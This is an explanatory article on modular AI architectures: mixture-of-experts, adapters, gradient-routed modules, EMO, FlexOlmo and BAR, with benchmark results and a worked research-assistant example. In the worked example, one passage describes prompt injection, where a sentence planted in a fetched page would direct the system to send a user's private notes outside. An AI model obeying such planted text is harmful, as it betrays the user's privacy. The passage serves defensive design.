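# Modular AGI architectures: separately trained, isolated and loadable parts under a scheduler

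## Building a general AI from separate parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work people do. A modular AGI architecture is a plan for building such a system from separate parts, called modules. Each module has a limited, stated job and a defined interface (the agreed form of everything that may pass into and out of it), so engineers can change or remove it without redesigning the rest. Another component, the scheduler, controls which module runs, when, for how long and with what resources.

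The plan has four requirements for every part. A team should be able to develop the part without rebuilding everything else, and to find and fix its faults without re-examining the whole system. An operator should be able to confine it to the files, network addresses and other parts that its job requires, and to activate it separately, so that its ability is present in the running system only when somebody needs it. A part can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, a separately trained part may be impossible to confine once it is running, and a well-confined part may still be too opaque to debug.

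The idea is older than today's language models. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a 1970s program that combined independent specialist programs, which posted their guesses to a shared database. Eric Drexler applied the idea to advanced AI. The post *Intelligence modules* credits him with the idea of splitting an AI into pieces with designated roles, and in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that general intelligence could consist of many coordinated services, each drawing on narrower ones.

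The alternative to a modular system is a monolithic model, a single network trained as a whole and not designed to be separated into parts. Large language models, the networks behind current chatbots, are usually monolithic. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) point out in *EMO* that an application that needs only code generation must still load the full model, and that a developer cannot isolate, update or improve one ability without retraining and redeploying everything. But they also judge that the obvious remedy, sorting the training data into fixed subjects and training a separate part on each, is too restrictive and lowers overall performance.

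Separate activation matters most for knowledge that can do harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the language model Beam among the highest-performing models on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting written and reviewed by virology experts. A high score shows knowledge, but not that a model could guide a person through every step of misusing it. The same knowledge helps both vaccine researchers and people who intend harm. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as having to either offer such an ability to everyone or withhold it from everyone. Developers can train a model to refuse, or filter its answers, but the model keeps the ability, and anyone who gets around these measures can use it.

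Roland and colleagues want a choice of capability profiles. A capability profile is the set of abilities a system has when a given set of modules is loaded. The cleanest way to get one is to train a separate model for each profile and leave the unwanted subjects out of its training data, but the cost rises with every profile. If an operator can switch four sensitive subjects on or off independently, there are sixteen profiles, so sixteen training runs are needed.

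### A research assistant in six parts

Suppose a company builds a research assistant from the following parts and puts them under a scheduler.

| Part | Job | What it may reach |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Breaks a request into steps | The request and short progress reports |
| Language core | Reads and writes text; holds general knowledge | The text that the scheduler passes to it |
| Code module | Adds skill at programming to the language core | Whatever the language core is processing |
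| Virology module | Adds specialist knowledge of viruses to the language core | The same, and only for cleared users |
| Private memory store | Keeps a user's notes and earlier results | That user's records |
| Tool runner | Fetches web pages and executes programs | A sandbox and a list of permitted addresses |

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact.

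A user without clearance for virology sends the assistant a link to a paper on how influenza spread through a group of schools. She asks it to read the paper, rerun the statistical analysis and write a one-page summary.

Before any model processes the request, the scheduler looks up her clearance and fixes the capability profile. It starts the language core with the code module attached and leaves out the virology module. The planner then returns a list of steps: fetch the paper, extract the data and the method, write a script, run it, compare the results with the published ones, and summarise. The planner has no power to carry out its own plan, a restriction that is already common advice. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act through tools, describes an emerging practice in which a planner states the steps and the criteria for success, and an executor carries out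 the steps under stricter permissions.

The tool runner fetches the page, which is the first text in the process that neither the user nor the company wrote. Someone may have planted a sentence in it, such as one telling the system to send the user's private notes to an outside address. This attack is called prompt injection. The planted sentence reaches the language core as text, just as the user's real instructions do. Xu counts untrusted retrieved content among the main security risks of systems that use tools.

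Next the language core extracts the method and, with the code module's help, produces a script. A checking program inspects the script, and the tool runner executes it in the sandbox with the network off. In Xu's general account, for every action the system collects an observation, retrieves relevant memory, proposes an action, validates the proposal and only then executes it. Here the relevant memory is the user's notes on an earlier influenza paper. The language core needs them for the summary, but the tool runner must never receive them, because its next web request could send them outside the system.

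The language core then writes the summary without the virology module. It can repeat what the paper states about the virus, but it lacks the specialist knowledge expected of the paper's readers, such as why a laboratory step tends to fail and how to rescue it. Leaving out the module therefore withholds stored knowledge but doesn't block knowledge that arrives in a document. If the company wants to keep detailed virology from uncleared users, it must also control which pages the tool runner may fetch.

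Another gap is harder to close because the language core learned some biology from general text. Roland and colleagues list this among the limits of their approach. They say it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate an unwanted ability from wanted ones that overlap heavily with it.

### Weights, context, experts and adapters

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set by training. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how wrong the output is (the loss), works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and makes those changes. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Pretraining repeats this over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained network further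 on a smaller body of text to adjust its behaviour or add a skill. A base model is a network from which developers derive several modules, or to which they attach them.

In ordinary training, articles on viruses and articles on cooking adjust the same weights. Nobody can simply remove virology from a monolithic model afterwards, because training doesn't confine it to particular weights.

The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, but the context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next output, changes from one request to the next. The assistant received the influenza paper through the context, whereas the virology module would have contributed through weights if it had been loaded.

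Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called the hidden state and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens in the context, and the feed-forward block then processes each token's hidden state separately. Both blocks add their results to the hidden state, and the next layer starts from the sum.

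A mixture of experts changes the feed-forward block. In place of one block, each layer holds several parallel ones, the experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. In the standard form that Wang and colleagues set out, the router gives every expert *i* a weight *p*ᵢ for the hidden state *x*, keeps the set *K* of experts with the highest weights, and adds up their outputs:

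$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_{i \in K} p_i \, E_i(x)$$

If three experts have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the top two run, the output is 0.6 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. Many designs add a shared expert that runs for every token. The advantage is that the model does less computation per token. Wang and colleagues' model has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts, but it uses only 8 experts, and about 1 billion parameters, for each token.

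Wang and colleagues found that the experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models specialize mostly in low-level features of text, such as prepositions and punctuation, rather than in subjects. Processing a single document therefore uses most or all of them. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a given subject, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. Reducing the loss to about 1 point required training a model from the start so that all tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts.

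*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports a similar negative result with a larger model, Command A+. In a preregistered test of expert groups that seemed to belong to a particular language or skill, only the Arabic group passed as a module. The experts linked to code did process code, but they were not specific to it. So a mixture of experts does not come with separate code and virology modules that can be removed. Its router picks experts for each token according to what lowered the loss in training, not according to permissions.

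An adapter is a small set of parameters that an operator can attach to a base model to change its behaviour, and can later detach. The common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large table of weights *W* unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds almost 17 million numbers, while two tables of 4,096 by 16 hold about 131,000 in total, less than one percent as many. Many adapters can thus share one base model. However, Roland and colleagues warn that an adapter may be too small to learn an ability on the scale of pretraining.

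Their own method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), builds the removable parts in during pretraining. Next to the large feed-forward block in each layer they place smaller ones, one for each sensitive subject, and they steer what the network learns from virology texts towards the virology block. In use, the layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where *h* is the hidden state, *E*ᵢ is block *i*, and *m*ᵢ is a switch with the value 1 or 0. The switch for the large general block is always 1. Nothing in the network learns to set the others: the operator sets them. For the user with the influenza paper, the code switch is at 1 and the virology switch at 0. Roland and colleagues tested the method on networks of up to 5 billion parameters, small by current standards, and judged it by prediction loss rather than by practical tasks.

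### Inside one network or as separate programs

The six parts of the research assistant are separate in two senses. The code and virology modules are weight-level modules, which are sets of parameters inside one neural network. The planner, the memory store, the tool runner and the language core (with any attached modules) are process-level modules, which run as separate programs and exchange messages with each other. A designer could also run the code module as a separate program with its own copy of the base model, but this would use more memory.

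The only control that weight-level modules give an operator is the ability to remove them. If the virology weights are not in the running network, no request can call on them, however it is worded. This is a firmer assurance than a trained refusal, although it covers only what those weights hold. Suppose a cleared user has both the virology and code modules switched on. In every layer, both blocks receive the same hidden state, and their outputs are added into one sum that every later layer works from. The operator therefore cannot let the code module handle a confidential data file while keeping the file from the virology module. The two modules exchange no messages that a guard could inspect or block.

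The operating system can confine modules that run as separate processes. For example, it can deny the tool runner access to the memory store's files, no matter how strongly a planted sentence influences the language core. People can also log the messages between programs, and a checking program can reject them. This confinement limits which paths are open, but it does not make the data on an open path harmless. The planted sentence in the influenza paper arrives by a path that the assistant needs to do its job.

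A separate program can also be highly capable. Drexler says that a very capable model could fill any role in his "open agency" model, in which separate AI systems propose plans, criticise them and carry them out. In the research assistant, the planner may well run on a second copy of the language core's network. If so, an operator who switches off the virology module in the language core has to switch it off in the planner too.

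## What makes a part a module

The research assistant's planner and language core run as separate programs, but both may use copies of the same network. Whether they are two modules or one depends on what "separate" means. Herbert Simon gave one answer for complex systems in general, David Parnas another for software, and Jerry Fodor a third for the mind.

### Weak links, hidden decisions and restricted knowledge

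Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable when its subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly. Links within each part are generally stronger than links between parts. The online essay *Complex systems* (2011) quotes two consequences that Simon drew. Over a short period, each part behaves approximately independently of the others, and over a long period it depends on them only in an aggregate way. For example, a firm's accounts department can work through an afternoon regardless of what the warehouse is doing. Over a year, its workload depends on how much the warehouse ships in total, but not on which parcel left on which day.

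Simon's definition concerns how much the parts interact. Parnas, in *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), dealt instead with how much the programmer of one part has to know about another. His principle, information hiding, is that each module should conceal a design decision behind its interface, so that a programmer can change the decision without touching the other modules. He compared two designs for a small program that builds an index from lines of text. In one, each module carried out one step of the work and relied on all the lines being in main memory, so storing them elsewhere would have meant changing every module. In the other, a single module stored the lines and the rest reached them through it, so only that module would have had to change.

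In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor described modules as informationally encapsulated, meaning that a module can draw on only limited information from the rest of the system. Information hiding instead limits how much information about a module is available to the other parts. One of Fodor's examples was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to a person who has just measured them, so that knowledge evidently doesn't reach the part of the visual system that judges length. He held that general reasoning is not encapsulated, because any belief may be relevant to any other.

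If he was right, encapsulation has a drawback in any system meant for general work. The research assistant's planner has no access to the user's private notes, so it cannot take into account that they already contain the analysis she is asking for.

A system can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. The step-by-step version of Parnas's indexing program may well be nearly decomposable, since each module does most of its work alone, but it hides almost nothing. A database that answers thousands of queries a second from another program hides how it stores its records, yet the two programs interact constantly. A language model behind a web service hides its workings from the programs that call it, but it has no encapsulation if those programs put all the information they hold into its context. For the research assistant, Parnas's property lets a team develop a part separately, and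 Fodor's is closer to what an operator needs to confine one.

### Removing a part to see what else changes

Weight-level and process-level modules both need a stated job. An operator must also be able to switch off a weight-level module while the rest of its network still runs. A process-level module must also have its own memory and exchange messages in an agreed format. A boundary alone does not make a part a module, since anyone can draw one around an arbitrary thousand weights. The practical test is to remove or replace the part and measure what else changes.

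For a weight-level module, the tester sets the part's output to zero (researchers call this ablation) and scores the network on many tasks. If *A*(*t*) is the accuracy on task *t* with part *P* in place, and *A*₋ₚ(*t*) the accuracy without it, then the damage is

$$\Delta_P(t) = A(t) - A_{-P}(t)$$

Removing a virology module should greatly reduce performance on virology questions and have almost no effect on anything else. To test a process-level module, the tester stops the program or replaces it with another that accepts and returns the same messages, then reruns the tests of the remaining modules.

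If damage to a part impairs one task and spares another, that is only weak evidence that the part is a module, because any damage to a system may hurt the harder task first. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A but not task B, and damage to another part impairs B but not A. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) calls this the gold standard.

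Removal can also mislead when two parts can do the same job. Taking out either one changes nothing, so a tester may wrongly conclude that neither does it. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) switched off one group of neurons to see whether the network needed it for a task, and switched off all the other groups to see whether that one was sufficient by itself.

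### Five parts under test

By the removal test, an expert in an ordinary mixture of experts is a component but not a module. Engineers can delete it and the network will still run, because the router picks from the experts that remain. But nobody can say what subject the expert handles, so nobody can predict which tasks its removal will damage. In an example from Wang and colleagues, their standard model, with all its experts, correctly worked out that a man who slept nine hours had slept three hours more than a friend who slept two-thirds as long. With only the 32 experts most relevant to such problems, a quarter of the total, it answered seven. With eight, it repeated the number 2005 over and over. The model's ability to solve this problem had depended on experts well outside the most relevant quarter.

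An adapter does better at removal, because detaching it turns *W* + *BA* back into *W* and the base model returns exactly to its earlier behaviour. It fails at replacement. Training fits *B* and *A* to the hidden states of one base model, so the adapter may no longer suit that model if the developer retrains it. In Parnas's terms, the base hides almost nothing from the adapter, which depends on decisions all through the base. A tester should also check what the adapter changes outside its job. If a code adapter also makes the assistant's prose terser, detaching it changes the prose as well.

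A tool-using language agent, such as the language core with its tool runner, divides at the process level. The company can replace one search program with another that takes a query and returns text, without retraining the language core. Removing the search program doesn't change the core's weights, but it may change the agent's behavior well beyond searching. For instance, the agent may answer from stored knowledge and give an outdated figure where it would have looked one up. The tester therefore has to score the whole agent as well as its remaining parts.

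Developers can also prompt one model into several roles, such as planner, writer and critic. These roles can be modular in their context but not in their knowledge, because they share the same weights. If the critic has its own process and context, a developer can rewrite its instructions without changing the writer's input. If the roles take turns in a single conversation, each role's input includes what the others wrote, so removing the critic's remarks changes the writer's input. In both cases, an error the network learned in training can appear in the writer's draft and pass the critic's review, and retraining the network to improve the critic also changes the writer.

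Nobody can run the replacement test on a brain region, and evidence from removal comes largely from injury. As Saha and colleagues note, researchers usually test for selectivity instead, checking whether cells or small volumes of tissue respond more to one function than to another. Such tests have given clear positive results in some domains, but extensive work on the human language network has found no reliable separation between the processing of grammar and meaning. Selectivity is a weaker test than removal, because a region can be active during a task that doesn't depend on it.

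### Whether ordinary training produces modules

Filan, Casper and colleagues found in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) that trained networks typically divide into groups of strongly connected neurons somewhat more readily than randomly initialized ones. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber trained masks to identify the weights responsible for a given function. They found that common networks fail to reuse the same part when that function is needed again, so a developer who repaired one copy of a faulty function would leave the other copies unchanged.

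Building separate parts into a network doesn't ensure that they divide the work, a problem Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie examined in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022). The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that systems of parallel modules perform well when the modules specialize, but that end-to-end training, which adjusts all the parts together to lower one overall loss, is not enough to make them specialize. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, also found in a toy network that modular wiring does not in general guarantee specialized functions. The wiring may have to be very sparse. The preprint *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021) obtained specialization from two dense sub-networks with few connections between them.

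Golechha and colleagues put a number on something close to Simon's near-decomposability. They divided the neurons of a layer into clusters and measured the share of squared connection strength that lies inside clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

A value of 1 means the clusters don't interact. An ordinary network trained to classify small images scored 0.6 when split in two, hardly above the 0.5 that a random split would give. So about 40 percent of the connection strength, measured this way, ran between the clusters.

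The researchers then split the layers into four clusters and changed the training loss to penalize connections between them. With this penalty, a small transformer learned to solve its arithmetic task completely while its clusters became fully separate. But the clusters specialized no more than arbitrary groups of neurons in an ordinary network. In the picture classifier, individual clusters became responsible for particular labels, such as "truck", but so did the groups in the unpenalized network. In the language model Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the researchers found hardly any specialization with or without the penalty, and the penalized version performed worse.

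The penalty produced smaller circuits. A circuit here is what remains after a program repeatedly deletes connections that don't help the network recognize a given label. Circuits in the ordinary picture classifier had on average 61 percent more parameters than those in the clustered one. The connections between clusters made up only 0.37 percent of the network's parameters, so losing them cannot explain the difference, and the network must have been organized differently. Smaller circuits are easier to inspect, although the researchers measured them only in small image networks. The paper was first titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), but the later version concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected."

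Golechha and colleagues suspect that their measure works at the wrong level of detail, and Saha and colleagues give a reason to take this suspicion seriously. Suppose one function of a network depends on *x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are the activities of two neurons, and another function depends on *x* − *y*. Switching off either neuron damages both functions. But a tester can set the sum to zero without changing the difference, so the two functions can be separated, though not by switching off individual neurons.

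Saha and colleagues searched for such directions in small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) trained on eleven simple cognitive tasks. They scored double dissociation between two tasks that have no computation in common. In one type of network, the score was 0.00 when they ablated individual neurons, 0.37 when they first rotated the coordinates, and 0.47 when they first applied a more general linear transformation. In vision and language models they also found separate directions for content and style, and for grammar and meaning, but there they checked only whether similar items lay close together and did not test what the model could still do after removing a direction.

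A module that is only a direction in a network's activations is less useful to an operator than a removable block. The operator can cancel the direction while the network runs, but the weights that produce it stay loaded, so anyone who controls the network can bring it back by no longer cancelling it.

### Training experts to work in groups

In May 2026 Wang and colleagues published EMO, a method for training a mixture of experts so that groups of experts can be used on their own. Methods such as FlexOlmo assign experts to subjects in advance. EMO instead relies only on the boundaries between documents, without subject labels. It assumes that most of the tokens in a document belong to one subject.

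1. The router computes its usual weights *p*ₜ for every token *t*, spread over 127 experts. One further expert runs for every token.
2. The training program draws a pool size *d* at random, between 8 and 127.
3. It averages the router's weights over the document's *T* tokens and keeps the *d* experts with the highest average as the document's pool: $\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\right)$.
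4. For each token it sets the weights of all experts outside the pool to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. The token's experts then come from the pool.

Suppose a layer has three experts, and its router gives the first token of a two-token document weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second token 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The averages are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25, so a pool of the two experts with the highest averages consists of experts 1 and 2. The second token then uses experts 2 and 1, with weights of about 0.86 and 0.14, instead of experts 2 and 3 as it would in a standard model. Repeated over a trillion tokens, this tends to make experts that often run together specialize together.

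Mixtures of experts usually have an extra penalty for leaving some experts idle. Computing this penalty over only a few documents at a time pushes the tokens of each document to spread over many experts, which is the opposite of what the pool is for. Wang and colleagues computed it over a much larger batch, so that each document could keep to its own set of experts. This was necessary for stable training.

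To extract a group of experts for a subject, the researchers ran sample questions through the model, ranked the experts by average router weight and kept only the top ones in each layer. A handful of examples was enough. The table gives EMO's percentage scores without further training. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests over many academic subjects, and each subject area has its own group of experts. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems.

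| Experts kept | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

The comparison model had the same architecture and training data as EMO and differed only in its training objective. It scored 42.4 on MMLU with all its experts. With only 16, it lost about 15 points, falling close to the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions, while EMO lost about 3 points. With all experts, EMO performed about as well as the comparison model, scoring slightly higher on MMLU and slightly lower on the other four sets of tests, with the largest relative gap on GSM8K (12.0 against 13.9). All of these scores are low by 2026 standards, and it is not yet known whether the groups of experts would remain coherent in a much more capable model.

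The effect was weaker when the pool rule was applied only in a final phase of 50 billion tokens, to a model already trained in the standard way. That model scored 38.8 on MMLU with 32 experts and 32.1 with 8.

The averages leave out one category, "Other", which collects questions that fit no subject. In a test on smaller training runs, EMO's groups of 32 and 8 experts did worse on these questions than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the abilities are localized. The result also suggests that work without a clear subject needs most of the network, and the planner in the research assistant does that kind of work.

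They also made a first attempt at separate maintenance by fine-tuning a group of 32 experts by itself and putting it back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it scored lower than the tuned group did alone.

The extraction tests all measure whether a group of experts is sufficient for its subject, not whether removing the group also removes the subject. The remaining experts may have learned some of it too. Wang and colleagues propose, as future directions, switching off groups connected with gambling or adult content in products for children and exposing biomedical experts only under certain conditions, but they report no such removal. Access control depends on the subject being removed along with the group, and Roland and colleagues designed GRAM to do this.

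## Training parts separately so that they work together

The company behind the research assistant might ask one team to train the code module and another the virology module. Both modules then have to work with the same hidden states inside the language core. EMO ensures this by training all its experts together. Teams that work separately, or that aren't allowed to share their data, need another way to keep their modules compatible.

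### Why separately trained networks fail to combine

Training determines what each position in a hidden state stands for, and two training runs can produce different results. Suppose two networks both learn to compute *x*₁ − *x*₂ with two hidden neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂. In network A, *h*₁ copies *x*₁, *h*₂ copies *x*₂, and the output is *h*₁ − *h*₂. In network B, *h*₁ copies *x*₂, *h*₂ copies *x*₁, and the output is *h*₂ − *h*₁. Both give the right answer, but averaging their weights gives a network in which both hidden neurons hold (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 and both output weights are zero, so it outputs zero for every input.

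Developers who want to merge several specialized models therefore start them all as copies of one trained network, so that the positions mean the same thing at the outset. They can then simply average the copies' weights. Another common method, task arithmetic, measures how far each copy's weights *θ*ₜ have moved from the original weights *θ*₀, adds up these changes and applies them to the original, scaled by a factor *λ*:

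$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{t} (\theta_t - \theta_0)$$

Such methods can work while the changes are small. With longer training, the copies diverge, and the same position may come to represent different things in different copies.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) shows that merging separately trained models can produce one that barely works. The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model separately for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The math and code copies went through mid-training, which is further pretraining on a large body of text from one domain, here up to 50 billion tokens. The researchers then averaged the copies' weights. The original model had a mean score of 31.3 across seven categories of tests, while the merged model scored 6.5, with 0.3 in mathematics and 0.1 in general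 knowledge.

Without mid-training, the averaged model scored 36.9, which is better than the original model. However, it scored only 32.9 in mathematics, far below the 55.8 of a math expert with the full training. Morrison and colleagues suspect that mid-training moves the copies too far apart to average, and the averaged model's score of only 6.5 with mid-training supports this.

Merging affects some parts of a network more than others. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the components of vision models and found the feed-forward layers the most sensitive to merging, followed by the attention layers. Merging the normalization layers, which rescale the hidden state, had almost no effect. This suggests keeping the feed-forward blocks separate and sharing the rest, as a mixture of experts does.

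### A frozen public model as a common reference

Placing separately trained feed-forward blocks side by side isn't enough, because they all have to work with the same hidden states. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, solved much of this problem by giving every part the same fixed surroundings during training. FlexOlmo is meant for organizations such as hospitals and banks, which have useful text but may not share it.

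All data owners start from the same public model, a 7-billion-parameter network that the researchers trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each owner copies the feed-forward block in every layer, giving each layer two initially identical experts. The owner then freezes the original experts and the attention blocks, so that training cannot change them, and trains only the copies on the private data. Because every owner freezes the same parts, all the copies learn to work with the same attention blocks and public experts. The owners then hand over their trained experts but not their data, and a developer places all the experts side by side in one model.

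In the merged model, each layer computes the usual mixture-of-experts sum:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k(r(x))} \text{softmax}(r(x)_i)\, M_i(x), \qquad r(x) = W_r\, x$$

Here *x* is again the hidden state, *M*ᵢ is expert *i*, and *r*(*x*) is the router's list of scores, which the softmax function turns into positive weights.

Normally a router has to train on everyone's data, since its job is to choose among all the experts. Shi and colleagues avoid this by splitting it into rows. The table *W*ᵣ has one row per expert, and the score of expert *i* is the product of its own row *r*ᵢ with the hidden state. Each owner can therefore train one row alone, and the developer stacks the rows:

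$$W_r = \begin{bmatrix} r_{\text{pub}} \\ r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_n \end{bmatrix}$$

An existing text-embedding model turns 1,000 documents into vectors, and the average of those vectors is the starting value of an owner's row. The row then trains together with the expert. The public row stays frozen for every owner. If owners could adjust it, the same score would mean something different in each owner's copy, and the scores would no longer be comparable after stacking.

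This procedure compares each private expert with the public one but never with another private expert. A news expert's row might learn to give a high score to anything that differs from ordinary web text, including mathematics. To make the rows more selective, Shi and colleagues add a negative number *b*ᵢ, the bias, to each private expert's score. The router prefers expert *i* to the public expert only if

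$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

Suppose a token scores 2.0 for the public expert and 2.3 for the news expert. A bias of −0.5 lowers the news expert's score to 1.8, so the public expert now scores higher. During training, this bias concentrates the news expert on text that clearly resembles its owner's data.

The fixed surroundings matter much more than the bias. In a test with four experts, the merged model averaged 46.7 with everything in place and 45.8 without the bias. Without the coordinated training, the average fell to 38.8, not much above the public model's 36.9, and the mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3.

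The experts still fit together only approximately. An expert in a late layer of the merged model receives hidden states that other owners' experts have altered in earlier layers, and it was not trained on such states.

### What FlexOlmo achieved on 31 tasks

The full model combines the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion parameters and uses four of its eight experts for each token. It averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41 percent, but the averages in their results imply a gain of about 24 percent for the full model and 30 percent for the version with four experts.

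Their other main claim, an advantage of 10.1 percent over earlier merging methods, does match the averages. The best of those methods, Branch-Train-Merge, which runs several specialized models and combines their predictions, averaged 47.6. FlexOlmo's developers also briefly tuned the stacked router on public documents that resembled the private ones. Without this step FlexOlmo averaged 51.3, so the separately trained rows worked nearly as well on their own.

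Most of the private experts were poor general models by themselves. The code expert averaged 30.7 over all tasks, well below the public model. The merged model scored 60.4 on MMLU, while no single expert scored above 56.5. But merging lowered scores in the experts' own subjects. The math expert's score on mathematics fell from 53.1 to 48.5, and the creative-writing expert's score on poems fell from 67.5 to 62.2.

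To measure how much is lost by keeping the data apart, the researchers trained an ordinary mixture of experts on all the data of the four-expert version together. It averaged 51.5, compared with 47.8 for FlexOlmo, but used twice as much computation. When limited to the same computation as FlexOlmo, the ordinary mixture could process only half the data and averaged 46.3. So separate training compares well when computation is the limit, but less well when a developer has enough computation to train on everything together.

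One research team held all eight datasets in this experiment, so the separate owners were imaginary. Real owners would also worry about what others could learn about their data from the weights. Shi and colleagues gave the model the opening words of 10,000 documents from the math data and counted how often it reproduced the continuation almost exactly. It did so for 0.7 percent of the documents, compared with 0.1 percent for a model that had not trained on them. They advise owners of sensitive text to train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can influence the weights.

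### Separate training after pretraining

Pretraining supplies knowledge, but post-training turns the network into a usable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training program reinforces the successful attempts. Morrison and colleagues extended the anchor method to these steps. Their method, Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR), starts from a finished 7-billion-parameter assistant and adds experts in three stages:

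1. Each team trains its expert next to a frozen anchor, which holds the feed-forward blocks of the starting model. The math and code experts go through mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The tool-use and safety experts need only fine-tuning.
2. A developer puts the anchor and the four new experts into one model. Where teams have changed layers that all the experts share, the developer averages the changed versions.
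3. The developer freezes everything except the router and trains it on 5 percent of the fine-tuning data, sampled from all the domains.

FlexOlmo's rule of freezing everything except the expert and its router row fails for tool use, because fine-tuning for it introduces new tokens, such as those that mark a function call. The embedding table, which turns each token into its first hidden state, and the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a prediction, have no trained entries for these tokens. With both frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above the 19.6 of a model without tool training. Unfreezing them raised the score to 46.4.

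The math expert's reward stayed flat throughout reinforcement learning when the shared layers were frozen. BAR therefore freezes all shared layers during mid-training, unfreezes the embedding table and the output layer for fine-tuning, and unfreezes all shared layers, including attention, for reinforcement learning.

This uses the same averaging that had ruined whole models, but this time Morrison and colleagues measured little or no loss, probably because the averaged layers had changed little. Mid-training changes only the new experts' feed-forward blocks and the routers, and BAR doesn't average those blocks. The attention blocks change only during reinforcement learning, for which the researchers set a learning rate 1,500 times lower than in mid-training. The result also fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that merging harms attention layers less than it harms feed-forward layers.

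The table compares BAR with the alternatives. "Chat" covers conversation and following instructions, and the overall score also includes knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Overall | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Averaging weights, with mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Averaging weights, without mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 42.6 |
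| Continued post-training | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 | 38.8 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 |
| Retraining, post-training only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Retraining, with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |

BAR scored 49.1, against 47.8 for a model retrained jointly without mid-training, but BAR's math and code experts had mid-training, so the difference can't be attributed to separate training alone. When the researchers included mid-training in the joint retraining, that model scored 50.5, and its largest lead over BAR was in code. They object that this option requires the original pretraining checkpoint and a fresh pass over all the mid-training data, which many developers cannot manage. The objection is fair, but it concerns resources and access rather than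 the quality of the resulting model.

Branch-Train-MiX, a method from 2024, also combines separately trained models into a mixture of experts. Each team trains a complete model without a frozen anchor. The method then turns the feed-forward blocks into experts, averages the remaining layers and trains the combined model further. In the comparison with BAR, it did better in mathematics and tool use but much worse in code, and it scored 23.9 in general knowledge, compared with 28.4 for BAR. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to drift. They say a model trained without an anchor can become a better specialist but fits less well with the others afterwards.

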